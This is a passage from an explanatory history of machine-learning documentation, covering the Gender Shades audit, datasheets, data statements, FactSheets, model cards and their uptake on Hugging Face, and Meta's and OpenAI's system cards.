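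The test photographs researchers normally used included few darker-skinned women. In IJB-A, a US government collection designed to be geographically diverse, darker-skinned women made up 4.4% of the people. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore collected the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, where many members are women. A dermatologist assigned each face to one of the six Fitzpatrick skin types, a scale doctors use to assess the risk of skin cancer. The researchers counted the three lightest types as lighter and the other three as darker. They preferred skin type to race because racial categories differ between countries, and people in the same category can have very different skin colours.

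They ran the portraits through the three products in April and May 2017. The table gives the share of each group that got the wrong label.

| Group | Share of portraits | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 100% | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |
| Women | 44.6% | 10.7% | 21.3% | 20.3% |
| Men | 55.4% | 2.6% | 0.7% | 5.6% |
| Darker skin | 46.4% | 12.9% | 16.5% | 22.4% |
| Lighter skin | 53.6% | 0.7% | 4.7% | 3.2% |
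| Darker-skinned women | 21.3% | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 25.0% | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 23.3% | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 30.3% | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |

Darker-skinned women were about a fifth of the people in the portraits but accounted for 61% to 72% of the errors. A company could still have used the overall figures to argue that its product was ready to sell.

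Buolamwini and Gebru checked whether photo quality caused the gap, since the European portraits were generally sharper and more uniform than the African ones. The gap remained among the South African portraits, which had a similar resolution to the European ones and showed 346 darker-skinned and 91 lighter-skinned people. Microsoft's product mislabelled 23.8% of the darker-skinned women in this set and nobody else, although the set included only about 27 lighter-skinned women. Official portraits are easy to classify because the lighting is steady and people face the camera, so everyday photographs would probably produce more errors.

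The test did not establish why the products failed. Buolamwini and Gebru suggested that darker skin might go together with face shapes or ways of presenting gender that were rare in the training data. Other researchers looked for causes, and *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images* (2018) examined features such as hair. *Understanding Fairness of Gender Classification Algorithms Across Gender-Race Groups* (2020) cited a finding that skin type had little effect, and described the causes as still poorly understood. The pattern persisted in *Does Face Recognition Error Echo Gender Classification Error?* (2021), in which researchers tested products from Amazon and Microsoft and a classifier of their own. All three were least accurate for African-American women.

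Customers could not have learned any of this from the three companies, none of which had published its product's results on the existing tests for this task. Microsoft warned that its service "may not always be 100% precise", and Face++ disclaimed any warranty of accuracy.

### Documents for data, models and services

Several groups of researchers proposed standard documents for machine learning in 2018, partly without knowing of each other's work. They chose different things to document and borrowed ideas from different industries.

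| Document | What it describes | Where the idea came from |
|---|---|---|
| Datasheet | A dataset of any kind | Datasheets for electronic components |
| Dataset nutrition label | A dataset, at first only small tables | Labels on packaged food |
| Data statement | A collection of speech or writing | Descriptions of participants in medical and psychological studies |
| FactSheet | A complete AI service | Declarations that a product meets a standard |
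| Model card | A trained model | Electronics datasheets and medical reporting rules |

Electronics manufacturers supply a datasheet with every component that gives its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. In *Datasheets for Datasets*, Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) asked dataset creators to do the same. The paper's questions cover a dataset's purpose, contents, collection, cleaning, uses, distribution and maintenance. Creators have to say, for example, who paid for the data, how much any hired workers earned, and whether the people in the dataset agreed to be included.

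Gebru and colleagues worded the questions to discourage yes-or-no answers. They did not want software to fill in datasheets, because they hoped answering the questions would make dataset creators think about their choices, preferably before collecting any data. They also warned that a datasheet does not prove what a dataset contains.

The idea of datasheets has lasted. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that organisations refuse to register any training dataset without one. *From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements* (2025) counted more than 2,000 citations each for datasheets and model cards, although developers often leave parts of their model cards empty. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) points out that the original datasheet questions cover maintenance in general but do not specifically ask how the creators keep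 a dataset secure.

*The Dataset Nutrition Label* (Holland, Hosny and colleagues, 2018) favoured automation much more strongly. Its prototype has seven modules, and only the one for basic facts such as size, licence and missing values is compulsory. Others chart the data or compare it with outside sources such as a census. Software can produce several of the modules. Holland and colleagues wanted data specialists to notice problems before building a model, when they are easier to fix. In their survey, 74% of respondents said their organisations had no explicit best practices for this kind of check.

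"The Dataset Nutrition Label" cites American food labels, which Congress made compulsory in 1990, as an encouraging precedent. A survey five years later found that about a third of consumers had stopped buying some food because of its label. This is only modest evidence for a dataset label, because food companies have to print their labels and shoppers see them when choosing what to buy.

In *Data Statements for Natural Language Processing*, Bender and Friedman (2018) asked researchers to describe the people who spoke or wrote their language data and the people who labelled it, including their ages, ethnicities and native languages. Earlier surveys of two conferences had found that between 33% and 81% of papers did not even name the language they studied, which always appeared to be English.

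Bender and Friedman illustrate the danger with an invented case. A hospital in the American Midwest builds a system that detects disease outbreaks from tweets, and a hospital in Abuja, Nigeria, adopts it. The system works badly there because the component that identifies each tweet's language was trained on edited British and American English, and it discards most of the local tweets as "not English". If the component had come with a data statement, the staff in Abuja could have spotted the mismatch before installing the system.

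Bender and Friedman estimated that writing a data statement takes two or three hours once the information is available. They also imagined how the idea could go wrong if a professional association made data statements compulsory in 2028. In their scenario, the number of papers from regions with few established researchers falls because reviewers reject them for missing paperwork, and other researchers reuse old datasets so that they can copy the existing statements. Bender and Friedman wanted people to gain experience with data statements before anyone set a fixed standard. They helped organise a workshop on the format in 2020, and Tech Policy Lab (2021) published a guide to the revised version.

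In *FactSheets*, Arnold, Bellamy and colleagues (2018) at IBM proposed a document for a complete service. They pointed out that a customer who buys speech translation may be using separate models to recognise speech, translate it and read out the result, without dealing with any of them directly. A system can also be unsafe even if all its parts are safe, or safe even if some of them are not. Meta made a similar case for system cards four years later.

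A FactSheet covers the service's purpose, performance, safety, security and history. Its questions include whether anyone has checked the service for robustness against adversarial attacks and how well it should perform on data unlike its training data. Arnold and colleagues connected documentation with robustness tests two months before the model card paper appeared. Their broad definition of "safety", which came from engineering research on risk and uncertainty, included fairness and whether people can understand a model's decisions.

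### The nine sections of a model card

Mitchell and colleagues posted *Model Cards for Model Reporting* in October 2018. They cited Gender Shades as evidence that customers needed better documentation. They proposed a model card of one or two pages to accompany the datasheet or other record of the model's data.

Above all, they called on developers to report results separately for each group or condition (disaggregated evaluation). Other industries had learned to do this after people were hurt. Car safety testers introduced crash-test dummies with typical female bodies only after researchers found that women were more likely than men to suffer serious head injuries in side impacts. Clinical trials that included only men had led doctors to give women excessive doses of some drugs. In 1998 the US Food and Drug Administration began requiring companies to break down trial results by age, race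 and gender.

The template has nine sections:

1. Model details: who developed the model and when, its version and type, how they trained it, its licence and where to send questions.
2. Intended use: the uses and users that the developer had in mind, and the uses that the developer advises against.
3. Factors: the groups of people, equipment and surroundings that may affect how well the model works, and which of them the developer tested.
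4. Metrics: the measures of performance, the reasons for choosing them, any threshold for a decision and the method of estimating uncertainty.
5. Evaluation data: the datasets behind the test results, why the developer chose them and how the developer prepared them.
6. Training data: the same information if possible, or at least how the data divide among the relevant groups.
7. Quantitative analyses: the test results for each factor and for combinations of factors.
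8. Ethical considerations: sensitive data, effects on matters such as health and safety, possible harms and attempts to reduce them.
9. Caveats and recommendations: remaining concerns, such as groups missing from the test data or further tests that the model needs.

Mitchell and colleagues based the warnings about unsuitable uses on the warning labels on food and toys. For instance, a developer might warn customers that a language model does not work on very short passages.

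The section on factors covers some of the conditions that robustness tests examine, but the template does not ask about deliberate attacks. A face detector may work less well in dim light, in humid air or with a different lens, and a customer who plans to install it outdoors needs to know this. Mitchell and colleagues asked developers to list the factors that probably matter and, separately, those they had tested, and to explain any difference. A developer who has no test photographs with skin-type labels must therefore at least tell readers that skin type was not tested.

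"Model Cards for Model Reporting" also recommended that developers test cases beyond the expected ones. For example, a company building a model for a workplace whose staff are all adults of similar backgrounds should test it on people like them, but also on children, elderly people and others outside the usual workforce. Those additional tests may expose faults that routine ones miss.

Mitchell and colleagues accepted that companies might have to withhold details of their training data in a model card for legal or commercial reasons, and they did not require anyone to reveal proprietary methods. Without these concessions, few companies would have published a card. But a model's faults may come from its training data, as Gebru and colleagues argued when they proposed datasheets.

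In *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024*, Kennedy-Mayo and Gord (2024) proposed replacing the template's section on ethical considerations with sections on trustworthiness and risk management. The new headings would match guidance from the European Commission's expert group, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The trustworthiness section would include robustness and security.

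### Single groups and combined groups

Mitchell and colleagues distinguished unitary results, which cover one characteristic at a time, from intersectional results, which cover combinations such as older women. They borrowed the idea of intersectionality from the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw, who used a failed lawsuit against General Motors to explain it. In 1976 Emma DeGraffenreid and others accused the company of refusing to hire Black women. The court found no discrimination because General Motors employed many women as secretaries and many Black people in its factories. But the secretaries were all white, and the Black factory workers were all men.

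The Gender Shades results can mislead in a similar way. Face++ mislabelled 16.5% of darker-skinned people and 4.7% of lighter-skinned people, but only 0.7% of darker-skinned men, the lowest rate for any combination of skin type and gender. Almost all of its errors on darker-skinned people were on women. A customer who saw only the results by skin type would wrongly expect it to do badly on darker-skinned men.

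Intersectional results need much more data. Splitting the 1,270 parliamentary portraits by two genders, six skin types and five age bands would leave about 21 people per group on average, so a single mistake would change a group's error rate by almost five percentage points. Mitchell and colleagues therefore asked developers to publish confidence intervals, which show how far off a result might be because few people were tested.

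Someone also has to decide which group each person belongs to. Mitchell and colleagues recommended using people's own descriptions of their race and gender, or stating that the labels record how others perceived them. Developers have to weigh the usefulness of such labels against privacy, and Mitchell and colleagues suggested asking legal and policy experts which groups developers may responsibly infer.

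### The smile detector and the toxicity classifier

Mitchell and colleagues wrote two sample cards, one of them for a smile detector. They trained and tested this model on separate parts of CelebA, a public collection of celebrity photographs. Its overall error rates, measured in several ways, were all between 4% and 14%. When they broke the results down by age and gender together, they found that the model's "smiling" labels were unreliable for older men, and they suggested training it further on photographs of such men.

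The celebrity photographs limit what a customer can conclude from these results. The test photographs came from the same collection as the training photographs, and celebrities are probably better lit and more practised at smiling than most people in family photographs. Mitchell and colleagues described the choice of data as a basic proof of concept.

The toxicity card described a product already in use, a classifier developed by Jigsaw, a sister company of Google. The classifier estimates how likely readers are to find a comment toxic, meaning rude or unreasonable enough to drive people out of a discussion. Paid workers labelled the comments used to train it, which came from sites such as Wikipedia and the *New York Times*. Jigsaw intended it to help human moderators and to give feedback to people writing comments. The card lists moderating comments without human involvement and judging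 individuals as uses to avoid.

To test the classifier, the researchers inserted words for different groups into template sentences, some toxic and some harmless. They used artificial sentences because real comments that mention certain groups are more often abusive, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the word from the effect of the abuse.

Their measure, pinned AUC, is the probability that the classifier scores a random toxic comment higher than a random harmless one. The testers calculate it on a mixture of comments that mention one group and comments that mention others. The mixture matters because a classifier that adds the same amount to the score of every comment containing the word "gay" could still rank those comments correctly among themselves, but it would score harmless comments about gay people above toxic comments about other subjects.

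Version 1 of the classifier did badly on several words, especially "lesbian", "gay" and "homosexual". A website that automatically deleted high-scoring comments could therefore silence people who merely mentioned their sexuality. Version 5, the latest at the time, performed much more evenly after the developers worked on the problem. Mitchell and colleagues concluded that every new version needs a new card, and that publishing a card with each release might have helped the developers catch the fault sooner.

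Users had already complained about version 1, so the card confirmed a known fault. The evidence of improvement is also limited, because the test sentences covered only a small set of very specific comments. They came from earlier research on this problem by a team that included Lucy Vasserman, who also co-wrote the card. Version 5 could do well on these sentences and still misjudge real conversations, where people mention their identities in many more ways.

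### Why a card should list several error rates

The smile detector's high false discovery rate for older men (the share of its "smiling" labels that were wrong) could mean that the model is worse at recognizing their smiles. The rate could also be high because older men smile less often in photographs, even if the model recognizes smiles equally well in every group.

Suppose a developer tests a smile detector on 200 people from group A and 200 from group B. In group A, 80 people are smiling. The detector identifies 72 of them and wrongly labels 12 of the other 120 as smiling. In group B, 160 people are smiling. The detector identifies 144 of them and wrongly labels 4 of the other 40 as smiling.

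| Measure (invented data) | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people smiling (the base rate) | 80 of 200 = 40% | 160 of 200 = 80% |
| Accuracy | 180 of 200 = 90% | 180 of 200 = 90% |
| False positive rate: non-smilers labelled as smiling | 12 of 120 = 10% | 4 of 40 = 10% |
| False negative rate: smilers labelled as not smiling | 8 of 80 = 10% | 16 of 160 = 10% |
| False discovery rate: "smiling" labels that are wrong | 12 of 84 = 14.3% | 4 of 148 = 2.7% |
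| False omission rate: "not smiling" labels that are wrong | 8 of 116 = 6.9% | 16 of 52 = 30.8% |

The detector has similar accuracy, false positive rates and false negative rates in both groups. But a "smiling" label is about five times as likely to be wrong in group A as in group B. "Not smiling" labels are wrong more often in group B, almost a third of the time.

The cause is the difference in base rates. Group A has 120 people who are not smiling, so a 10% false positive rate produces 12 false alarms, mixed in with only 72 correct detections. Group B has just 40 people who are not smiling, and its 4 false alarms are mixed in with 144 correct detections. If p is the base rate, FPR the false positive rate and FNR the false negative rate, the false discovery rate is:

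$$\mathrm{FDR} = \frac{\mathrm{FPR}\,(1-p)}{\mathrm{FPR}\,(1-p) + (1-\mathrm{FNR})\,p}$$

The top of the fraction is the share of the whole group that the detector wrongly labels as smiling, and the bottom is the share it labels as smiling, rightly or wrongly. The formula gives 0.06 ÷ 0.42, or 14.3%, for group A and 0.02 ÷ 0.74, or 2.7%, for group B.

A developer cannot remove the difference in false discovery rates without creating another one. To lower group A's rate to 2.7% while still finding 72 smiles, the detector could raise only 2 false alarms among the 120 people in that group who are not smiling. Its false positive rate would then be 1.7% for group A and 10% for group B. Any detector that finds some smiles and raises some false alarms has this problem when base rates differ.

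Researchers have turned several of these comparisons into definitions of fairness. Equality of opportunity requires the same false negative rate for every group, and equality of odds requires the same false positive rate as well. The invented detector meets both definitions but fails a third, which requires a "smiling" label to be equally reliable for every group. Arnold and colleagues noted in their FactSheets proposal that some definitions of fairness provably conflict.

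Which error rate matters most depends on the person. Somebody browsing an album of smiling pictures will notice false discoveries, because the album shows only the pictures that the detector picked. A person whose smiling photographs never appear in it suffers from false negatives. Mitchell and colleagues recommended that developers publish all four error rates and explain which they had tried hardest to reduce. In the older men's case, a reader could then compare false positive rates to see whether the model really misread their faces more often.

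Even experts can mix up these rates. Buolamwini and Gebru defined their error rate as what the table above calls the false discovery rate. But for the label "female", that rate would be zero in any group of only women, because it contains no men to mislabel. Their figures make sense only as the share of each group's faces that got the wrong label. Averaging the four combined groups' rates, weighted by group size, reproduces the overall error rates for Microsoft and IBM and comes close for Face++.

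### What a card cannot prevent

A developer can mislead readers without writing anything false. In the invented example, a card that gave only accuracy and the false positive and false negative rates would make the detector appear to work equally well for both groups. A developer could also test on easy photographs, leave out a group, or choose a threshold that makes the model look better. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledged that a card depends on its writer's integrity and that standards would not soon prevent misleading cards.

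Arnold and colleagues had proposed stricter rules for FactSheets. They did not want suppliers to choose their own measures and test conditions, and hoped that precise standards, which did not yet exist, would let customers repeat the tests. A supplier could add results to a FactSheet but never delete any, and every change to the service would require a new version. These rules would make it harder to hide a bad result after publication, but a supplier could still omit one from the start. They also proposed that FactSheets be voluntary at first.

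For these reasons Mitchell and colleagues wanted model cards to be accompanied by outside audits, adversarial testing and better ways for users to report problems. Gender Shades was an outside audit. Buolamwini and Gebru needed no cooperation from the companies, and they built a new test because the usual ones included so few darker-skinned women. A company that used the usual tests and honestly reported the results in a model card might have missed the failure.

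Kennedy-Mayo and Gord report a concern that model cards suit practitioners and regulators better than the people affected by a model's decisions. Mitchell and colleagues hoped these people would use the cards to seek remedies, but offered no evidence that such readers could interpret a false discovery rate. They left it to future research to study how different readers understand and use model cards.

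## 2019 to 2024: model cards in practice

Google published its first model cards for commercial products in November 2019, ten months after Mitchell and colleagues presented the idea at FAT*. SiliconANGLE (2019) reported that the cards covered Face Detection and Object Detection, two features of a Google service that analyses customers' images. Google Cloud said it wanted the cards to help developers choose a model for each purpose. By July 2020 the company had also written cards for MediaPipe, its open-source collection of computer vision models.

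Writing a model card was slow, because a developer had to examine the data, test the model on different subsets of it and explain the results to people who had not built the model. *Introducing the Model Card Toolkit for Easier Model Transparency Reporting* (Fang and Miao, 2020), a blog post by two Google engineers, describes software that Google released to speed up the work. The toolkit has a fixed list of fields for a card. If a developer has trained the model with Google's pipeline software, the toolkit can fill in some fields automatically, such as the model's test scores and the number of examples of each class in the data. The developer writes the rest by hand, including the intended uses, limitations and ethical considerations, and a template turns everything into a web page.

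Hardly anyone seems to have used the toolkit. Bhat, Coursey and colleagues (2023), in *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation*, searched GitHub, the main site for sharing code, and found one public project with a card made with it. Companies may have used it privately, which such a search would miss. Bhat and colleagues suspected that the toolkit automated the wrong part of the job, since it could copy test scores into a card but gave little help with the sections that require thought about what could go wrong. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, lists the project as archived, with its last change in July 2023.

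### The cards for GPT-2 and GPT-3

OpenAI had a model card for its language model GPT-2 by August 2019. It was releasing the model in stages, smallest version first, partly to see whether people would misuse it. In November it released the largest version, with 1.5 billion parameters, and updated the card.

GPT-2 could continue almost any piece of text, whereas the smile detector in the original proposal had only one task, so OpenAI's *GPT-2 model card* (2019) gave less space to test results and more to warnings. OpenAI did not support uses that required the generated text to be true, because the model did not distinguish fact from fiction. It also advised against putting GPT-2 into systems that interact with people unless the deployer first studied the biases relevant to that use. Mitchell and colleagues had wanted developers to test for such problems before release, but OpenAI left much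 of this testing to its users. It admitted that it was hard to know what "disciplined testing procedures" could reveal everything such a broad model might do.

OpenAI tested the two largest versions of GPT-2 for gender, racial and religious bias and found no statistically significant difference between them. It concluded that people should be similarly cautious with all four versions, which is sensible advice but goes further than a comparison of two versions can support. OpenAI acknowledged in *GPT-2 1.5B release* that the tests were not comprehensive. The card also covered misuse, which the original template hardly mentions. OpenAI had built a detector that recognised GPT-2's writing with about 95% accuracy, and it warned readers not to rely on any single detection method.

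OpenAI added a card to GPT-3's public repository of files between early June and 18 September 2020. A copy of OpenAI's *GPT-3* (2020) archived in June had material such as sample outputs and statistics about the training data, but no card. In September OpenAI also published a card for a much smaller model that it had trained with human feedback to summarise English text, and again credited Mitchell and colleagues.

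### Two departures from Google

By early 2021, two of the researchers who proposed model cards had left Google on bad terms. Gebru left in December 2020, after managers asked her to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or remove the names of Google employees from it. She said Google had fired her, while Google said she had set conditions for staying and it had accepted her resignation.

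Google fired Mitchell in February 2021, saying that she had copied thousands of files and shared them with outside accounts. According to press reports, she had used a script to search her email for evidence of discrimination against Gebru. She had also raised concerns about censorship of research at the company.

Google's model card toolkit outlasted both departures. In late 2021 Mitchell joined Hugging Face, whose website lets people share and download trained models. The company was already using model cards, and its site became the place where most developers came across them.

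### How the Hugging Face card works

Each model on Hugging Face has its own repository. If the repository contains a file called README.md, the website shows its contents on the model's main page under the label "Model card". Programmers have long put a README file in their projects to explain what the code does, so many developers were already used to writing one.

The main part of the file is free text, under whatever headings the developer chooses. Above it, the developer can add a short block of metadata, with labelled entries for facts such as the model's language, licence, task and training data. The website uses these entries in its search filters, so a model with the entry "language: nl" appears when somebody filters for Dutch.

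Hugging Face originally kept the cards together in its software library's repository, then moved each one to the repository of the model it described. *Migrate model card from transformers-repo* is the change that moved GPT-2's card. Hugging Face staff had written part of that card. They said that the training data contained a lot of unfiltered internet content and that OpenAI had not released it publicly, and they quoted OpenAI's warnings. On *gpt2 medium*, the page for a medium-sized version, they sorted OpenAI's text under new headings. "Direct use" covers research on language models, "downstream use" includes writing assistance, poetry and chatbots, and "misuse and out-of-scope use" contains the warning about the truth of the model's output. These warnings are on the same page where users can download the model.

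This design probably spread model cards because writing one took no new software and filling in the metadata made a model easier to find. But Hugging Face did not check what a card contained before publishing it. A file with two sentences of installation instructions got the same label as a full account of a model's errors, so the number of cards on the site is a poor measure of how many developers followed the original proposal.

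### What 32,111 cards contained

In *What's documented in AI?* (2024), Liang, Rajani and colleagues examined all 74,970 models on Hugging Face as of 1 October 2022. The models came from 20,455 user accounts, and the number of models was doubling about every 22 weeks. Of these models, 32,111 (42.8%) had a card, though the paper also gives the share as 44.2%, apparently by mistake. The models with cards accounted for 90.5% of all downloads.

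Liang and colleagues used software to search for keywords that marked each section of a card. The table gives the share of cards with each section.

| Section | All 32,111 cards | Cards of the 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Developers mostly described how they had made their models and left out how well they worked. Only about one in thirteen models, including those without cards, had a section on limitations. Keyword searches can miss information under unusual headings, so the true figures may be somewhat higher. Sections on training were becoming more common, while the share of cards with sections on limitations or evaluation was falling.

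Few model cards had an environmental section, but it was becoming more common, largely because software was documenting carbon emissions for developers. Of the 639 cards that had one, 542 had text matching a template from Hugging Face's automated training tools, which build a model and write part of its card.

Even the completed sections often gave little detail. Only 8.1% of the sections on uses mentioned improper uses. Evaluation sections tended to give a single score for the whole test set, without separate results for different groups. Cards averaged 191 words, although those for the 100 most downloaded models averaged 521.

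François and colleagues wrote in April 2026 that Hugging Face hosted over two million models, most of them with some form of documentation. That would be an improvement on 42.8%, but they gave no count of documented models, and "some form" could include very brief documentation. Leading developers' own reports in 2025 and 2026 were also sometimes late or incomplete.

### Whether a card brings more downloads

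Popular models have longer cards, but this may be because well-funded teams produce both better models and better documentation. To test whether the cards themselves make models more popular, Liang and colleagues added cards to existing models.

They chose 42 models from the 5,000 most downloaded, all created in 2021 or 2022 and with no card or one of at most 100 words. A Hugging Face employee, who was also one of the paper's authors, wrote a detailed card for each. This took 40 minutes on average and produced about 600 words. For comparison, they randomly selected 92 similar models and left them alone. They then compared average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after the change, using a method called difference-in-differences:

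$$\text{effect} = (T_{\text{after}} - T_{\text{before}}) - (C_{\text{after}} - C_{\text{before}})$$

T is the average downloads of the models that got cards, and C is the average for the comparison models. Liang and colleagues first divided each model's downloads by its own earlier average so that a few very popular models would not dominate the averages. Subtracting the second bracket removes changes that affected all the models, such as the site's growth.

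They uploaded the cards in two batches a week apart. The cards had no visible effect in the first batch, of 26 models, where downloads rose by 2.2%, against 2.4% in the comparison group. In the second batch, of 16 models, downloads rose by 29.0% (95% confidence interval 10.6% to 47.5%), while downloads in the comparison group did not change significantly.

Liang and colleagues suggested that Thanksgiving might have hidden an effect in the first batch. This is not very convincing, because the holiday fell on 24 November 2022, within the three weeks after both uploads, and would have affected the comparison models too. Downloads rose by about 12% on average across all 42 models, with nearly all of the increase coming from the second batch. They called for larger randomised studies, and until somebody does one, the claim that a good card attracts users is plausible but weakly supported. Downloads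 are also a rather odd measure of a card's success, since a good card should persuade some people not to use the model.

### Scoring cards against the original proposal

Bhat and colleagues studied far fewer documents, 132 in total, but read them all. They collected 50 cards for popular models on Hugging Face, 24 cards from GitHub, 28 from companies, and 30 README files from GitHub projects that did not mention model cards. The README files let them see whether using the term "model card" made any difference.

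The researchers turned the proposal's nine sections into 22 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a document explained when not to use the model. They had first tried to judge how well each topic was covered, but the raters disagreed too often. The scores therefore show only whether information was present, not whether it was correct or complete. Several researchers tested the questions on smaller sets of documents and clarified the ones that caused the most disagreement. One researcher then scored all the documents.

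More than half of the documents gave the model's type, its date or version, its intended uses and some description of the inputs it was meant for. Each of the other 18 kinds of information appeared in fewer than half. Only 32% mentioned unsuitable uses, and only 35% discussed bias or ethics. Fewer than 10% explained how the developers had dealt with an ethical problem, and fewer than 10% supported their discussion with measurements.

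The Hugging Face cards were, on average, about as informative as README files not labelled as model cards. Only one of the 50 discussed ethics or bias. Cards from companies and from GitHub developers who had chosen the format did better. The label seems to have helped little when a website applied it automatically, though developers who choose to write a model card may be more careful to begin with.

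Model cards varied in how precisely they described a model's uses and limits. The card for a Dutch language model described it as a Dutch pre-trained model, without saying whether it suited news, reviews or social media. Nvidia's card for PeopleNet, which finds people, bags and faces in images, included details that someone installing cameras in a car park could use. It gave the exact image size and warned that the model may fail when an object is smaller than 10 by 10 pixels, when too much of it is hidden or when the light is poor.

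Bhat and colleagues thought that developers wrote documentation too late, so they built a tool called DocML for JupyterLab, a program in which many data scientists write and run code. DocML shows the sections of a model card beside the code, with a short explanation and examples of good cards. It also warns users about empty sections before they export a card, and lets them link each section to the code it describes. The researchers wanted to nudge developers to think about ethics while still building the model.

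A study tested DocML, a tool for writing model cards, on 16 data scientists, split randomly into two groups of eight. Both groups learned about model cards beforehand, but only one had DocML. Each participant got code with a poor model card and spent about 20 minutes choosing between two models and improving the card, then about 20 minutes building and documenting another model. Three people in the DocML group added something about ethics, such as the model's use of race as an input, and nobody in the other group did.

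That is promising but weak evidence. If three of the 16 would have written about ethics anyway, a random split would put all three in the DocML group one time in ten. One of the three also had technical trouble and got the tool only near the end of the second task. DocML did not make the cards more accurate either. The researchers had planted three contradictions between the card and the code, and the eight DocML users made nine corrections in total, while the other eight participants made ten. The tool's clearest benefit was that its users spent less time looking for the code that a section described.

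### Why developers leave sections empty

Developers rarely gain much from writing a good card. Bhat and colleagues argue that teams neglect documentation in favour of work that seems more urgent, such as getting a product to market. They cite an earlier study of 45 practitioners in 28 organisations, which identified documentation as one of the biggest challenges in building machine learning products. The data scientists who build a model may also work separately from the engineers who put it into a product, so the person writing the card may not know what readers need.

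Writing a card need not take long, as the 40-minute cards show, though those presumably drew on information that already existed. Google's "substantial time and effort" included evaluating the models, which takes the most work. A developer can describe the training process from memory, but reporting separate results for different groups may require new data and new tests. This difference in effort would explain much of the pattern that Liang and colleagues found.

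Intended use poses a different difficulty. Hugging Face's study of its users found that limitations and uses were the hardest sections to write. The developer of a smile detector can list its likely uses in a few lines and test each one. The GPT-2 card shows how this approach no longer works when users can ask a model for almost anything. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (Tamkin, Brundage and colleagues, 2021) reported on an October 2020 workshop where researchers from OpenAI and from Stanford and other universities discussed open research questions about GPT-3, a larger model.

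Test data often lack the labels needed to report results separately for different groups, as the smile detector's photographs lacked labels for skin type. Google's tutorial for its toolkit used census data, which include demographic details, but collections of web pages usually lack information about who wrote them. Developers who adapt another developer's model know even less. Some of the cards that Liang and colleagues read state only that the new model may have the same biases as the BERT model it is based on. This is honest, but it gives customers nothing they can measure.

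### Child-safety classifiers

François and colleagues blame the market for the lack of model cards in child safety. Hundreds of general-purpose models compete for developers, they argue, so a supplier who explains a model's limits can win trust and customers. The contrast with child safety is striking, but the mixed download results make their explanation less certain than they suggest.

Software can detect known abuse images by matching them against a database, and the dominant tool for this is Microsoft's PhotoDNA, which dates from 2009. Fewer than five classifiers for detecting new images are commercially available. When platforms disclose using an outside classifier for this, it is usually Thorn's Safer or Google's Content Safety API. Google had published model cards for two other image products in 2019. Buyers are few and switching is expensive, so a vendor loses little by not documenting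 its classifier. François and colleagues describe basic transparency standards in this field as entirely absent, though elsewhere in their article they say there is "little" standardised documentation.

They want vendors to report error rates separately for photographs and AI-generated images, and by the child's age, gender, skin tone and region. Other child-safety models need different documentation. A tool for detecting grooming, in which an adult builds a child's trust in order to abuse them, may be trained on real or invented conversations, and may not work in other languages or with new slang. A tool for detecting self-harm can miss a child in danger, or put vulnerable young people under surveillance when they are only looking for support.

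Such tests are unusually hard to run because possessing abuse images is illegal in most cases. Few organisations can assemble a test set, let alone one with labels for age and skin tone. Independent researchers cannot collect child abuse images to test a detector, as Buolamwini and Gebru did with portraits of politicians to test gender classifiers. Customers therefore depend on what the vendor publishes even more than buyers of other models do.

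## 2022 and 2023: system cards, from Instagram to GPT-4

A model card covers only one model, so Meta wrote its pilot system card, in February 2022, about Instagram's feed ranking as a whole. Within two months OpenAI was using the term "system card", at first only as a file name, for a document about the dangers of an image generator. In March 2023 OpenAI published the *GPT-4 System Card*, a long account of what could go wrong with its new language model. Most developers have since used the term for roughly this kind of document.

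### A system card for Instagram

A technical paper behind the pilot, *System-Level Transparency of Machine Learning* by Procope, Cheema and colleagues, explains what a model card leaves out. In a ranking system, models often use the outputs of other models. One might turn a picture into a list of numbers that summarises its content, and another might use those numbers to predict whether somebody will like the post. A fault in the first model may therefore show up only in the second model's predictions, and separate cards for the two might not reveal the connection. Ordinary software and human reviewers can also affect the system's results.

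Outside experts advised Meta to explain where a model's outputs go in the product, what the company does as a result and how this affects different groups of users. Meta's Responsible AI team then decided to document whole systems. Instagram was a convenient place to start because its Equity team had already introduced model cards, mainly to make staff think about unintended consequences before a launch.

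The system card that Procope and colleagues designed contains model cards. A reader starts with a short description of the system and a diagram of its components, and can click on a model to open its card. For components that are not models, such as human review, the system card summarizes how well they perform. The reader can also go through an example step by step and change it to see how the system responds.

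Procope and colleagues admitted that people had to make and update most of this by hand, including the diagram. Meta also constantly tests new features on some users, so one card may not describe what everybody sees. To avoid helping attackers, they suggested giving different readers different levels of detail. An ordinary user might learn which personal information the system uses and how to opt out, while a specialist could judge whether the models suit their task. They left for future work information about fairness, robustness and accountability, which earlier proposals for model cards and FactSheets had treated as central.

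Meta published many more cards in June 2023. *Introducing 22 system cards that explain how AI powers experiences* (2023) covers 14 features of Facebook and eight of Instagram, including search, notifications and suggested accounts. Each card has four sections: an overview, an explanation of how the system works, instructions for customising the results, and a description of the main models that predict what a person will want to see. For example, a model may predict interest in a post from its number of likes, how long the user watches videos and how often the user has liked the same person's posts. A user who wants fewer such posts can unfollow the person or click "Not interested".

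Meta listed only the ten most important prediction models for each system, because people had told it that too much technical detail made the cards harder to understand. This is sensible for ordinary users, but none of the cards' four sections is for test results, so a researcher could not use them to find out whether a system worked worse for some groups.

Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said that when people cannot see how the systems work, "the worst fears and the worst suspicions" fill the gap. In *Meta is lifting the curtain on Facebook and Instagram's elusive recommendation algorithms*, Robison (2023) reported that The Verge, a technology news site, had raised the concern that users might understand well how the recommendations work and still be uncomfortable with them.

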